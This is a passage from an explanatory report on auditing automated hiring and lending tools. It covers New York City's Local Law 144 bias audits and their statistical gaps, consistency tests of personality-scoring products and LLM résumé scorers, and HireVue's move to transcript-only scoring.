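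Removing a trait from a model can even widen a gap. If the same fact about a borrower means different things for different racial groups, a model without race still treats it the same way for everyone. In hiring, the legal ban on adjusting test scores by race would probably prevent a vendor from including race for this reason.

The second approach also removes proxies, but someone has to identify them first. Zip code is the standard example of a proxy for race, yet Gillis could predict race better from ordinary mortgage variables than from zip codes. Many harmless-looking facts can also reveal a trait when combined.

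The third approach allows only inputs that a regulator has approved. This gives the regulator more control but doesn't guarantee smaller gaps. In the simulation, a short list of traditional variables predicted default less accurately than the full set. Such a list could also exclude people without a formal credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities.

Gillis thinks all three rest on a mistaken search for causes. A model's data may show that owners of Android phones repay loans less often, but buying a different phone wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. The model captures only the correlation, so asking why an input matters may have no useful answer.

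Gillis proposes a three-stage test in which the lender fixes its pricing rule, the regulator applies the rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers, and the regulator then examines the prices. The regulator could check whether the rule treats similar borrowers alike, or whether it widens gaps compared with the lender's previous method. It could also keep the borrowers' data secret so that the lender can't tailor its rule to them. Gillis adds that raw disparities are rarely of interest by themselves.

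Other legal scholars disagree. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for each input, based on how courts apply Title VII. Gillis objects that the test is so strict that even traditional credit variables would probably fail it. Gillis's later paper, *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (2024), examines a technical compromise in which the developer includes race when fitting the model, then gives everyone the same value for race when using it. Differences between models still led to meaningful differences in outcomes.

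### How far the pymetrics data support this

The pymetrics results are good evidence against relying on a list of inputs to detect racial gaps. The models didn't use names, race or sex, and the 2020 auditors found no obvious proxies in the training data. An auditor who had stopped there would have had little reason to expect a gap of 29 points in 82 positions, which only the outcomes of real applications revealed.

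However, pymetrics had tested outcomes on past players before release, which is close to the procedure Gillis recommends. Keeping the test data secret from the vendor would have prevented some manipulation, but it wouldn't have made the players resemble the applicants for a finance job. The regulator would still need to know who was likely to apply, which is a question about how the employer uses the model.

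Gillis's criticism also applies to only part of a pipeline review. A reviewer who asks why a feature is in the model may get an unsatisfactory answer, for the reasons she gives. But a reviewer can ask how the vendor chose its test group, or why it used one model for several jobs, without tracing the causal effect of any input. The answers might have revealed the risk in advance, though not which positions would fail or by how much.

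The study also leaves both of her suggested questions open. Without a measure of ability, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models treated similarly qualified people alike, and they had no record of how the 156 employers chose applicants before using pymetrics. Their nearest comparison was an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. That experiment measured whether employers contacted applicants with comparable résumés, so comparing its 7 percent with the 10.6 percent for pymetrics can't show whether the games made hiring more or less equal.

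## New York City's mandatory bias audits

BABL AI's 2025 audit of pymetrics followed a formula from New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Mayuga, a former commissioner of the department, told the council that the law bans employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law requires an outcome-only audit, so New York is the best place to see what such audits achieve when they are compulsory.

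### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city interprets that phrase narrowly, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

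Suppose two companies buy the sales assessment described earlier. One interviews everyone who scores above the cut-off. The other gives the score 40 percent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion of the résumé 60 percent. Only the first company needs an audit, although an applicant would get the same score from both.

An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places these duties on the employer rather than the vendor, mainly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, according to Groves and colleagues (2024) in *Auditing Work*.

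The auditor calculates results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that passes or rejects people, these results are each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

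The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The auditor doesn't have to ask why the tool uses a feature, whose records the vendor trained it on, or whether its scores predict job performance.

### What the median can miss

Employers set different cut-offs for the same tool. The median gives auditors a dividing line that they can apply to any set of scores, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, with these results:

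| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or above | 16 | 4 |
| 80 to 89 | 14 | 16 |
| 70 to 79 | 20 | 30 |
| Below 70 | 50 | 50 |

Half of the 200 applicants score 70 or above, so the median is just under 70. Fifty men and fifty women score above it, so the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer requires a minimum score of 80 for an interview, it interviews 30 men and 20 women, and the ratio is 0.67. With a minimum of 90, it interviews 16 men and 4 women, and the ratio is 0.25.

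The problem can arise with ordinary scores. On the sales assessment, about 55 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women would score above the median, so the published ratio would be 0.82, even though the ratio fell to 0.62 at a strict cut-off.

Measuring scores against the median can also show a disparity that is absent from an employer's decisions. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 0.67. But an employer that rejects only the ten lowest scorers, five men and five women, selects both groups at the same rate.

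Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores. That would add little work, since the auditor already has every score.

### One published audit: HackerRank's cheating detector

HackerRank sells online tests that employers give to job candidates, mainly programmers. Its image-analysis system takes webcam pictures during a test and checks them for signs of cheating. It flags a candidate if 90 percent of the pictures show no face, if any picture shows two or more faces, or if different people appear at different times. Recruiters can then look at the pictures and decide whether the candidate should continue.

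HackerRank's system flags candidates rather than selecting them, so the law's formula doesn't fit it easily. In the company's published audit summary (HackerRank, 2024), a candidate counts as selected if the system does not flag them. HackerRank lacked data on the race and sex of its real candidates, so it used photographs from FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 pictures from Flickr labeled by race and sex. HackerRank ran the test itself in June 2024, and BABL AI checked the work.

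The results cover 28,000 photographs, half of men and half of women. Every selection rate and impact ratio is 1.000. BABL AI gave the system an overall "PASS" but warned that the test data were limited in amount and quality. It made no finding on whether the law covers the system.

The software found a face in nearly all of these photographs, whatever the person's race or sex. This matters because a detector that often missed dark-skinned faces would report those candidates as absent. The test was also stricter than real use in one way, because it flagged every picture without a detected face, while a real candidate would be flagged only if they were missing from most of the pictures.

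But photographs on Flickr may be better lit than a webcam picture taken in a bedroom at night. The published rates also cover only the flag for a missing face. HackerRank would need several pictures of the same person to test whether the system mistakes one person for two, and the summary gives no results for such a test. A disabled candidate with an assistant in the room might trigger the flag for a second face, and the summary lists disability among the traits HackerRank did not test.

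Even the size of the test is unclear. HackerRank wrote that it used 100 images per category, but the results table has at least 2,000 for every combination of race and sex. If the system missed none of 100 faces, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, compared with about 0.15 percent if it missed none of 2,000.

Counting unflagged candidates as selected also makes the impact ratio insensitive to large differences in how often groups are flagged. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest white candidates and 20 percent of honest Black candidates. Their selection rates would be 0.99 and 0.80, giving an impact ratio of 0.81. The system would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though an honest Black candidate was 20 times as likely to be flagged as an honest white candidate. An auditor would see the disparity by comparing the rates at which the two groups were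 flagged.

BABL AI did more than the law required. Its criteria included a risk assessment covering bias at every stage of the system's development, which is a step toward a pipeline review. However, the public summary shows only that HackerRank passed this part, not which risks the company identified or what it did about them.

### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated scoring, but the law doesn't cover all of it, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

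Of the 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The audits therefore revealed possible disparities, but the law did not require employers to do anything further. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, because an audit can compare a dozen or more groups, some of them small.

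Pooled data made it hard to know whose applicants the figures described. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and the researchers thought these probably included results from the same analyses. The figures posted by JetBlue, an airline, may therefore have partly described people who applied to Burlington, a clothing retailer. Pooling can also hide gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

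The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13, although the law requires an audit every year. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which made the two harder to compare.

### How missing data could turn a pass into a failure

Most audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing it for well over half. Auditors have to report how many people they left out for this reason. Gerchick and colleagues used those numbers to calculate how far the true impact ratios could be from the published ones.

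Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 190 of 400 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50 and 47.5 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.95. Another 200 applicants did not give their race. The researchers' method assumes that all of them belong to the group in question, first that the tool rejected every one and then that it selected every one. The group's selection rate must then lie between

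s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x),

where a is the number of known applicants from the group, s is the number of those the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose race is unknown. For the Black applicants, the limits are 190 / 600, or about 32 percent, and 390 / 600, or 65 percent. Dividing both by the white rate of 50 percent gives an impact ratio anywhere between 0.63 and 1.30.

When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group, so they also tried assuming that these applicants had the same racial mix as everyone else. In the example, about 57 of the 200 would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.83. Under this assumption, the share of published ratios that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28 percent.

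The second figure is probably more realistic, but it also rests on a guess, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to give their race. Both figures show only how often a reader can't tell whether a tool failed.

Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone's race, because the employer knows which of the applicants with missing data the tool selected. If it selected 90 of the 200 and rejected 110, the worst case is that all 110 rejected applicants were Black and none of the 90 selected were. The Black selection rate would then be 190 / 510, or about 37 percent, and the impact ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, which the law does not require.

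### Employers decide whether the law applies

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for bias audits from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

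The researchers explain that nobody outside a company can tell whether it is breaking the law by not publishing an audit. The employer might not use such tools, or it might have decided that a recruiter's judgment carries more weight than the score. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have received bad results and kept them private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used covered tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

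In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This is compatible with Gerchick and colleagues' finding that about half of audits had at least one low ratio, because an audit with 30 ratios is included in that half even if only one is low. Their sample was also larger and later.

Published audits may also be more favorable than unpublished ones. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios before their study began.

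An employer with bad results has a financial reason to hide them. At $1,500 a day, fines for a single violation would total at most $547,500 over a year without a published audit. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a low published ratio could help the plaintiff. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence of how hiring tools in the city treat applicants in general.

### Where the auditors' numbers come from

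Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often has the records and may worry about revealing trade secrets. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data.

Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is.

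A table of selection rates would not reveal any of these faults. An outcome-only audit can be simple to calculate and still depend on how the auditor chose the records and who assigned people to groups. Someone has to check those decisions, just as a reviewer would check a model's training data.

### Weak enforcement and the proposals of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

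Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took those 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. The department therefore checked companies that were at least trying to comply, and this review could not catch an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

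The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of published audits, interviews, and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because applicants usually can't tell whether a covered tool rejected them, so few would complain even if violations were common. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

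The city may now become more active. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Samuel Levine, the department's new commissioner, has emphasized enforcing existing laws against AI companies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

A much broader bill, Introduction 2602, was before the council in October. According to Tomkowitz (2026) in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, it would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz, who represents the US Chamber of Commerce, opposes mandatory approval and would prefer risk assessments and documentation for high-risk uses only. Either approach could cover parts of a hiring tool's development that Local Law 144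 leaves out, depending on what the validation or documents had to include.

### The case for a narrow measure

Once an auditor has a list of applicants with their groups and results, the calculation the law requires takes very little time, however many features the model uses. This simplicity is an advantage, especially for small employers, which may be unable to afford a pipeline review.

A simple formula is also easy to check. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the published selection rate didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. They could spot this because both counts were published. Because every employer has to report the same kind of figure, the researchers could also combine results from 22 vendors in one dataset.

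Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed valued having a mandatory standard measure, provided it suits its purpose. One compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Another said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and start thinking about responsible use. A company that has done this will find a later pipeline review easier.

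In practice, the figures are less comparable than they should be. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently. The arithmetic is simple, but auditors also had trouble getting data from vendors, which makes the audits more expensive.

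These are mostly reasons to improve the measure rather than abandon it. The city could keep the formula but require results for each job at the cut-off the employer actually uses, along with the selection rate for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. It could also collect the audits in one public archive. These changes would cost little, since employers should already have most of the data.

Even an improved audit wouldn't show whether the sales assessment identifies good salespeople. The city would need evidence that perhaps only the vendor has, and it has little power over vendors based elsewhere. But it has power over employers, so it could bar them from using a tool unless its vendor gives the auditor a validation study and a description of the training data.

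## Two personality-scoring tools tested for consistency

An auditor working under New York's law has to compare groups of applicants, but doesn't have to score the same applicant twice. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) scored the same people repeatedly with Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or an online profile. The researchers, from New York University, had no access to either vendor's code. They bought subscriptions for about $3,000 in total and ran their tests between November 2020 and September 2021, so the results describe the versions sold then.

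### What the tools claimed to measure

Both products gave each candidate four scores from a personality model called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scored the Big Five traits, which psychologists have studied much more than DiSC. These are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which Humantic AI reversed and called emotional stability. An employer could rank candidates by how closely they matched an ideal personality, or keep only the 25 with the highest steadiness scores.

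The vendors published little evidence that their tools worked. Humantic AI reported 80 to 100 percent accuracy and Crystal reported 80 percent, based partly on users' own ratings, but neither explained its method in detail. According to DiSC's website, its scores were "not recommended for pre-employment screening."

Psychologists have long argued about whether personality tests belong in hiring. A 1965 review found little evidence that such tests predicted performance, and although the Big Five made them more acceptable in the 1990s, some researchers still consider their validity disappointing. Rhea and colleagues set this dispute aside. They wrote down the assumptions built into the tools and tested one of them, that a person's score doesn't depend on irrelevant details of the input.

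### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers recruited 94 people aged 21 to 40, of whom 89 supplied a résumé, 92 a LinkedIn profile and 32 a Twitter account. For each test, they compared the scores from two versions of the input that, as far as possible, differed in only one respect.

They first checked whether people kept their places in the ranking, by correlating the two sets of scores for each trait. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a standard that psychologists recommend for decisions about individuals. This still allows a fair amount of movement. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and an employer passes the top half each time, the share of passing applicants who would fail on the other version is

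arccos(r) / π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. That is 14 percent at a correlation of 0.90, 20 percent at 0.80 and 33 percent at 0.50.

The researchers also checked whether one version generally produced higher scores. Suppose every applicant's steadiness score is one point higher from a Word file than from a PDF. The correlation is 1 because the order hasn't changed, but people who sent Word files have an unfair advantage on a list that mixes the two formats. If half the scores instead rise by two points and half fall by two, the average stays the same but the order can change. A tool passed a test only if every trait met both requirements.

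| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | Failed (PDF and plain text) | Passed (PDF and Word) |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | Failed |
| Source of the text, such as résumé or LinkedIn | Failed | Failed |
| Nothing, with the same résumé scored twice in a row | Passed | Passed |
| Nothing, with the same résumé scored 31 days apart | Passed | Failed |
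| LinkedIn profile scored seven to ten months apart | Failed | Failed |
| Twitter account scored seven to nine months apart | Not applicable | Passed |

The table is a poor way to decide which tool was better, because Humantic AI had nine traits that could fail and Crystal had four, and a single correlation of 0.89 would count as a failure. The table also marks Humantic AI's 31-day result as a failure, but the paper's written summary of the results leaves it out.

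Crystal's inconsistency across file formats is the clearest finding, because the two files contained the same words. Some participants' scores for steadiness and conscientiousness jumped from one cluster of values to another. Random variation is an unlikely cause, since Crystal scored the plain-text résumés consistently, both immediately and a month later. The researchers found no sign that either format generally produced higher scores, so an applicant couldn't have gained an advantage by choosing one. Humantic AI's scores for some traits did generally shift in one direction, for example when a résumé included a LinkedIn address.

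A résumé and a LinkedIn profile contain different information, so some difference between their scores is easier to excuse. But both products let employers rank candidates scored from résumés against candidates scored from LinkedIn profiles. The comparison of LinkedIn profiles over several months is the hardest to interpret, because participants may have edited their profiles and the vendors may have updated their models.

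The sample was also young and included only about three Black participants, so the researchers could learn little about whether scores were less stable for Black applicants. Lower stability would be a form of unequal treatment that average scores don't reveal.

### A personality attached to an email address

Humantic AI's trouble with LinkedIn addresses arose because the software stored the connection between an email address and a LinkedIn profile when a résumé contained both. It then returned the same personality for any later document containing that email address. The researchers confirmed this by submitting documents that were blank except for the email address.

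Humantic AI sometimes connected the wrong people. One participant had listed contact details for references, and the software linked a reference's email address to the participant's LinkedIn profile. If that reference had later applied for a job through the same software, they could have been given the participant's personality score. The score from a LinkedIn profile also changed after the researchers submitted a résumé linked to it that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The website's opt-out option didn't seem to work.

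This fault would have made Humantic AI look more reliable. A blank page that gets the same score every time counts as perfectly consistent, so a reviewer who only rescored complete résumés would have missed the problem. The researchers noticed it because they compared scores from different sources and found that many were suspiciously identical. They then removed names, email addresses and links from the résumés in most of their Humantic AI tests.

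One week into the project, Humantic AI discovered that the researchers were auditing its product and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, whereas the pymetrics auditors worked with the company. Working independently let them choose their own questions but meant giving up possible access to the data and the model, so they could show that Crystal's scores changed with the file format, but not why. They had no reason to think Humantic AI changed its product after discovering the audit, but couldn't rule it out. Neither company appears to have published a reply to the results.

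### How much an unstable score can predict

If Crystal scores someone's steadiness at 70 from a PDF and 40 from the same words in plain text, at most one score can be right, and the employer doesn't know which. Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product can be considered a valid testing instrument.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a pass mark of 0.90, because validity falls only in proportion to the square root of reliability. Suppose steadiness, measured perfectly, would correlate at 0.30 with performance. A score with a reliability of 0.90 would correlate at 0.28, and one with a reliability of 0.50 at 0.21. A tool that narrowly failed the test could therefore be almost as useful as one that passed. The conclusion is easier to defend if it means that the vendors have to supply the evidence. They were selling a measurement of individuals, and neither had published a study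 showing that its scores predicted anything at work.

### Why random scores pass a bias audit

Suppose a tool ignores the résumé and gives each applicant a random score. Half the applicants are men and half are women, and the tool passes everyone who scores in the top half. New York's formula for scored tools also divides applicants at the median, so an auditor there would calculate the same impact ratio from the scores as from the pass rates.

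| Applicants in each group | Chance that the impact ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 66% |
| 100 | About 12% |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a million |

With a thousand applicants in each group, the random tool is almost certain to pass. Adding applicants only makes this worthless tool more likely to pass, whereas more data normally makes an audit more trustworthy.

Adding noise to scores can even turn a failing result into a passing one in an audit that checks only outcomes. Suppose 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women pass a test with perfectly reliable scores, for an impact ratio of 0.6. The vendor then adds a random number to every score, with four times the variance of the scores within each group, and keeps the cut-off at the men's average. Half the men still pass, and the share of women who pass rises to about 41 percent, which raises the ratio to 0.81. The scores' reliability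 falls from 1 to 0.2, and a correlation of 0.30 with job performance would fall to 0.13.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by measuring two things separately when a language model chooses between two résumés. If the candidates are equally qualified, each demographic group should be chosen about half the time. If one candidate is clearly better qualified, the model should choose that person. A model that chose at random would meet the first standard but would pick the better candidate only half the time.

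A lottery is impartial, but an employer could run one for free, and the applicants would know that their personalities had nothing to do with the result. Stoyanovich (2023), one of the researchers who tested Humantic AI and Crystal, cited the audit in comments to New York's rule-makers. She argued that tools that don't work also hurt employers, who waste money on them and miss well-qualified candidates.

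### Personality from language models

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to score applicants' personalities, as Humantic AI and Crystal did. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, collected résumés from 72 students, who also completed a standard 30-question test of the Big Five. Three language models read each résumé, with the name and other personal details removed, and labeled the student high or low on each trait. The researchers split the students' test scores at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The models were right between 44 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the model and the trait.

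One of the models, gpt-oss-20B, labeled all 72 students high in conscientiousness. The researchers then had a fourth model rewrite each résumé to suit a job advertisement, and gpt-oss-20B again labeled everyone high. It would therefore get a perfect result on a consistency test for this trait. If an employer accepted everyone with the label, the impact ratio would be 1 for every group. But the label can't help an employer choose between applicants, because everyone gets it.

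Koizumi and colleagues also report that the three models didn't agree with one another, but this is partly due to the statistic they used. Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often they use each label. For conscientiousness it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Yet the models agreed most of the time, mainly because they labeled nearly everyone high. The published counts imply that all three gave that label to at least 57 of the 72 students.

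The researchers chose small models that could run on a single graphics card, to avoid sending résumés to outside companies. They expected the choice of model to make little difference, which is doubtful because the leading models of 2026 are much more capable. The high and low labels also separated students near the median who hardly differed. Still, even a better model can only use what is in the résumé, and as Koizumi and colleagues point out, people don't usually include signs of neuroticism there.

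Interviews may reveal more, but the earlier studies that Koizumi and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, three language models' personality ratings based on interviews correlated at no more than 0.27 with people's traits. In another, a model that read transcripts of video interviews did about as well as conventional personality tests, but it made systematic errors on some traits.

Irrelevant details in images could also affect a score. Lab Manager's *Claims AI Can Boost Workplace Diversity Are ‘Spurious and Dangerous’* describes a University of Cambridge study in which changes in clothing or lighting produced radically different personality readings. According to AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022), the tool was a "toy version" of the models its makers believed companies used, so the result isn't evidence about any particular product.

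### The same CV, ten times

The closest recent equivalent of the 2022 audit tested job-match scores rather than personality scores. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal. It posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and submitted the same CV to each. *Humanless Resources?*, the group's report, found that Talenteria's scores for the legal officer applications ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and that its scores for a technologist's job ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten identical technologist applications a match of 28 percent.

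In a later round, the researchers set a minimum score of 6 on Talenteria, and two of the identical legal applications fell below it. The software should have rejected both but left them unsorted, which is a separate fault in how the platform used the score.

Talenteria's automated video interviews also gave different scores to the same scripted answers, from 4.9 to 6.0 for the legal job. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency because the sessions were not identical. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) reports that the interviewer generated different follow-up questions each time, and the candidates answered all of them with the same evasive sentence.

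Manatal did not respond. Talenteria (2026) conceded that its match scores "may involve some variability" and argued that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. That is a fair point, but Talenteria gave no figures for either its software or human reviewers. It said it had since replaced its GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models, tied its scoring more closely to each job's requirements and let recruiters override the match score. It also releases a new version about once a month. The updates may improve the scores, but two people who apply for the same vacancy a few weeks apart may be scored by different models.

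Purely random variation is cheap to reduce, because the vendor can score each CV several times and average the results. If two scorings of the same set of CVs correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k scorings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If two scorings correlate at 0.6, averaging six raises the reliability to 0.90. Averaging wouldn't correct a fault like Crystal's if a PDF produced the same odd score every time, so the vendor would also have to vary the file format and the source of the text. An employer can check for both problems before signing a contract, since Privacy International needed only free trials and two staff members' CVs for its tests.

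## HireVue's video interviews: face, voice and transcript as inputs

HireVue, another of the vendors in the 2019 survey, sells software that records job applicants answering interview questions. Recruiters can watch the recordings, or a model can score them. In early 2021 only about 20 percent of HireVue's customers used the automated scoring, according to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021). Some of HireVue's models once used applicants' faces and voices as well as their words. They now use only a transcript, which another company's software produces.

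### From a recorded answer to a score

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes three steps for scoring an interview answer. Speech recognition software from Rev.ai first turns the answer into text. A language model then converts the text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. HireVue made this model by adapting RoBERTa, a public model from Facebook, to interview answers. Finally, a regression model turns the numbers into a score for one competency, such as adaptability. HireVue has models for 19 competencies, and each employer uses the ones that suit the job.

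The target variable is a human rating. HireVue trained about 60 people to rate recorded answers on a five-level scale from novice to expert, and two or three of them rated each answer. An applicant's score is therefore an estimate of how these raters would have rated the answer.

| Input or step | What it could reveal or distort |
|---|---|
| Video (older models) | Skin color, age, a head covering, or a condition that affects facial movement |
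| Voice, such as pitch and pace (older models) | Sex, age, accent or a stammer |
| Transcript | More errors for some accents and for deaf speakers |
| Language features | Word choices that differ by age, sex, race or education |
| Scoring model | Any bias of the people who rated the training answers |

Video can influence a model that reads only transcripts if the model is trained to predict ratings from people who watched the recordings. In a study that HireVue's researchers published, the raters were supposed to judge only the content, but they watched the recordings, so they saw each applicant's face and heard the accent. If they marked down a group that also tended to use different words, a text-only model could learn that bias from the transcripts.

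HireVue's data cleaning may have left its model with few examples of answers from people with unusual speech. The company filtered out training answers with audio problems or too few words, and it re-rated or removed those on which raters strongly disagreed. Both rules could exclude people who are hard to understand. A reviewer would want to know how many answers HireVue removed and whose they were.

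### Why HireVue stopped analyzing faces

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. EPIC objected to the use of "tens of thousands" of biometric data points in algorithms that were in some cases secret even to HireVue (EPIC, *Consumer Cases*). It also considered the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition (EPIC, 2021).

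In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. It said it did so because language models had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. She didn't define predictive power, but if a model explained 40 percent of the variation in ratings, 0.25 percent of that would be a tenth of a percentage point. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, gave the critics more credit than the press release did, saying that in view of people's concerns about bias, the data "wasn't worth the incremental value".

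HireVue took longer to remove facial features from its models than its announcement suggested. It removed them from existing models only when each one came up for annual review, and it hadn't finished by December 2020. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company was still using intonation. By 2025 HireVue said it used neither facial features nor intonation.

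Comparing selection rates would probably not have led to this decision. HireVue was already testing its models for adverse impact, so the ones that used facial data had presumably passed. The argument against using facial data came from measuring how much it improved the predictions, as a reviewer would for any doubtful feature. EPIC could ask whether it helped but couldn't check, because only HireVue had the necessary data.

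### An audit of one use case

HireVue published the results of an outside audit on the same day. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had carried it out in April and May 2020. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered one use case, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, including students. The software ranked candidates by their answers and game results. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

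ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organizations representing autistic and minority candidates how the assessment could fail them. This prompted HireVue to look at what happened to answers with too little content to score, which it sent to a human reviewer. About 5 percent of videos went to a reviewer, and the rate differed between ethnic groups because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know."

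HireVue responded by letting the model score short answers, which closed the gap in referrals. It is less clear whether this helped the candidates, because the model presumably gives "I don't know" a low score and ORCAA published no comparison of how these candidates did before and after the change.

The audit excluded custom assessments, which predict an outcome the client chooses and so carry the greatest risk of reproducing bias in the client's records. ORCAA considered validity only in the narrow sense of whether the models predicted trained raters' scores or psychometric test results. HireVue had not finished its own study of accents, and it considered disability only when a client had the data. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's word that it had made the promised improvements.

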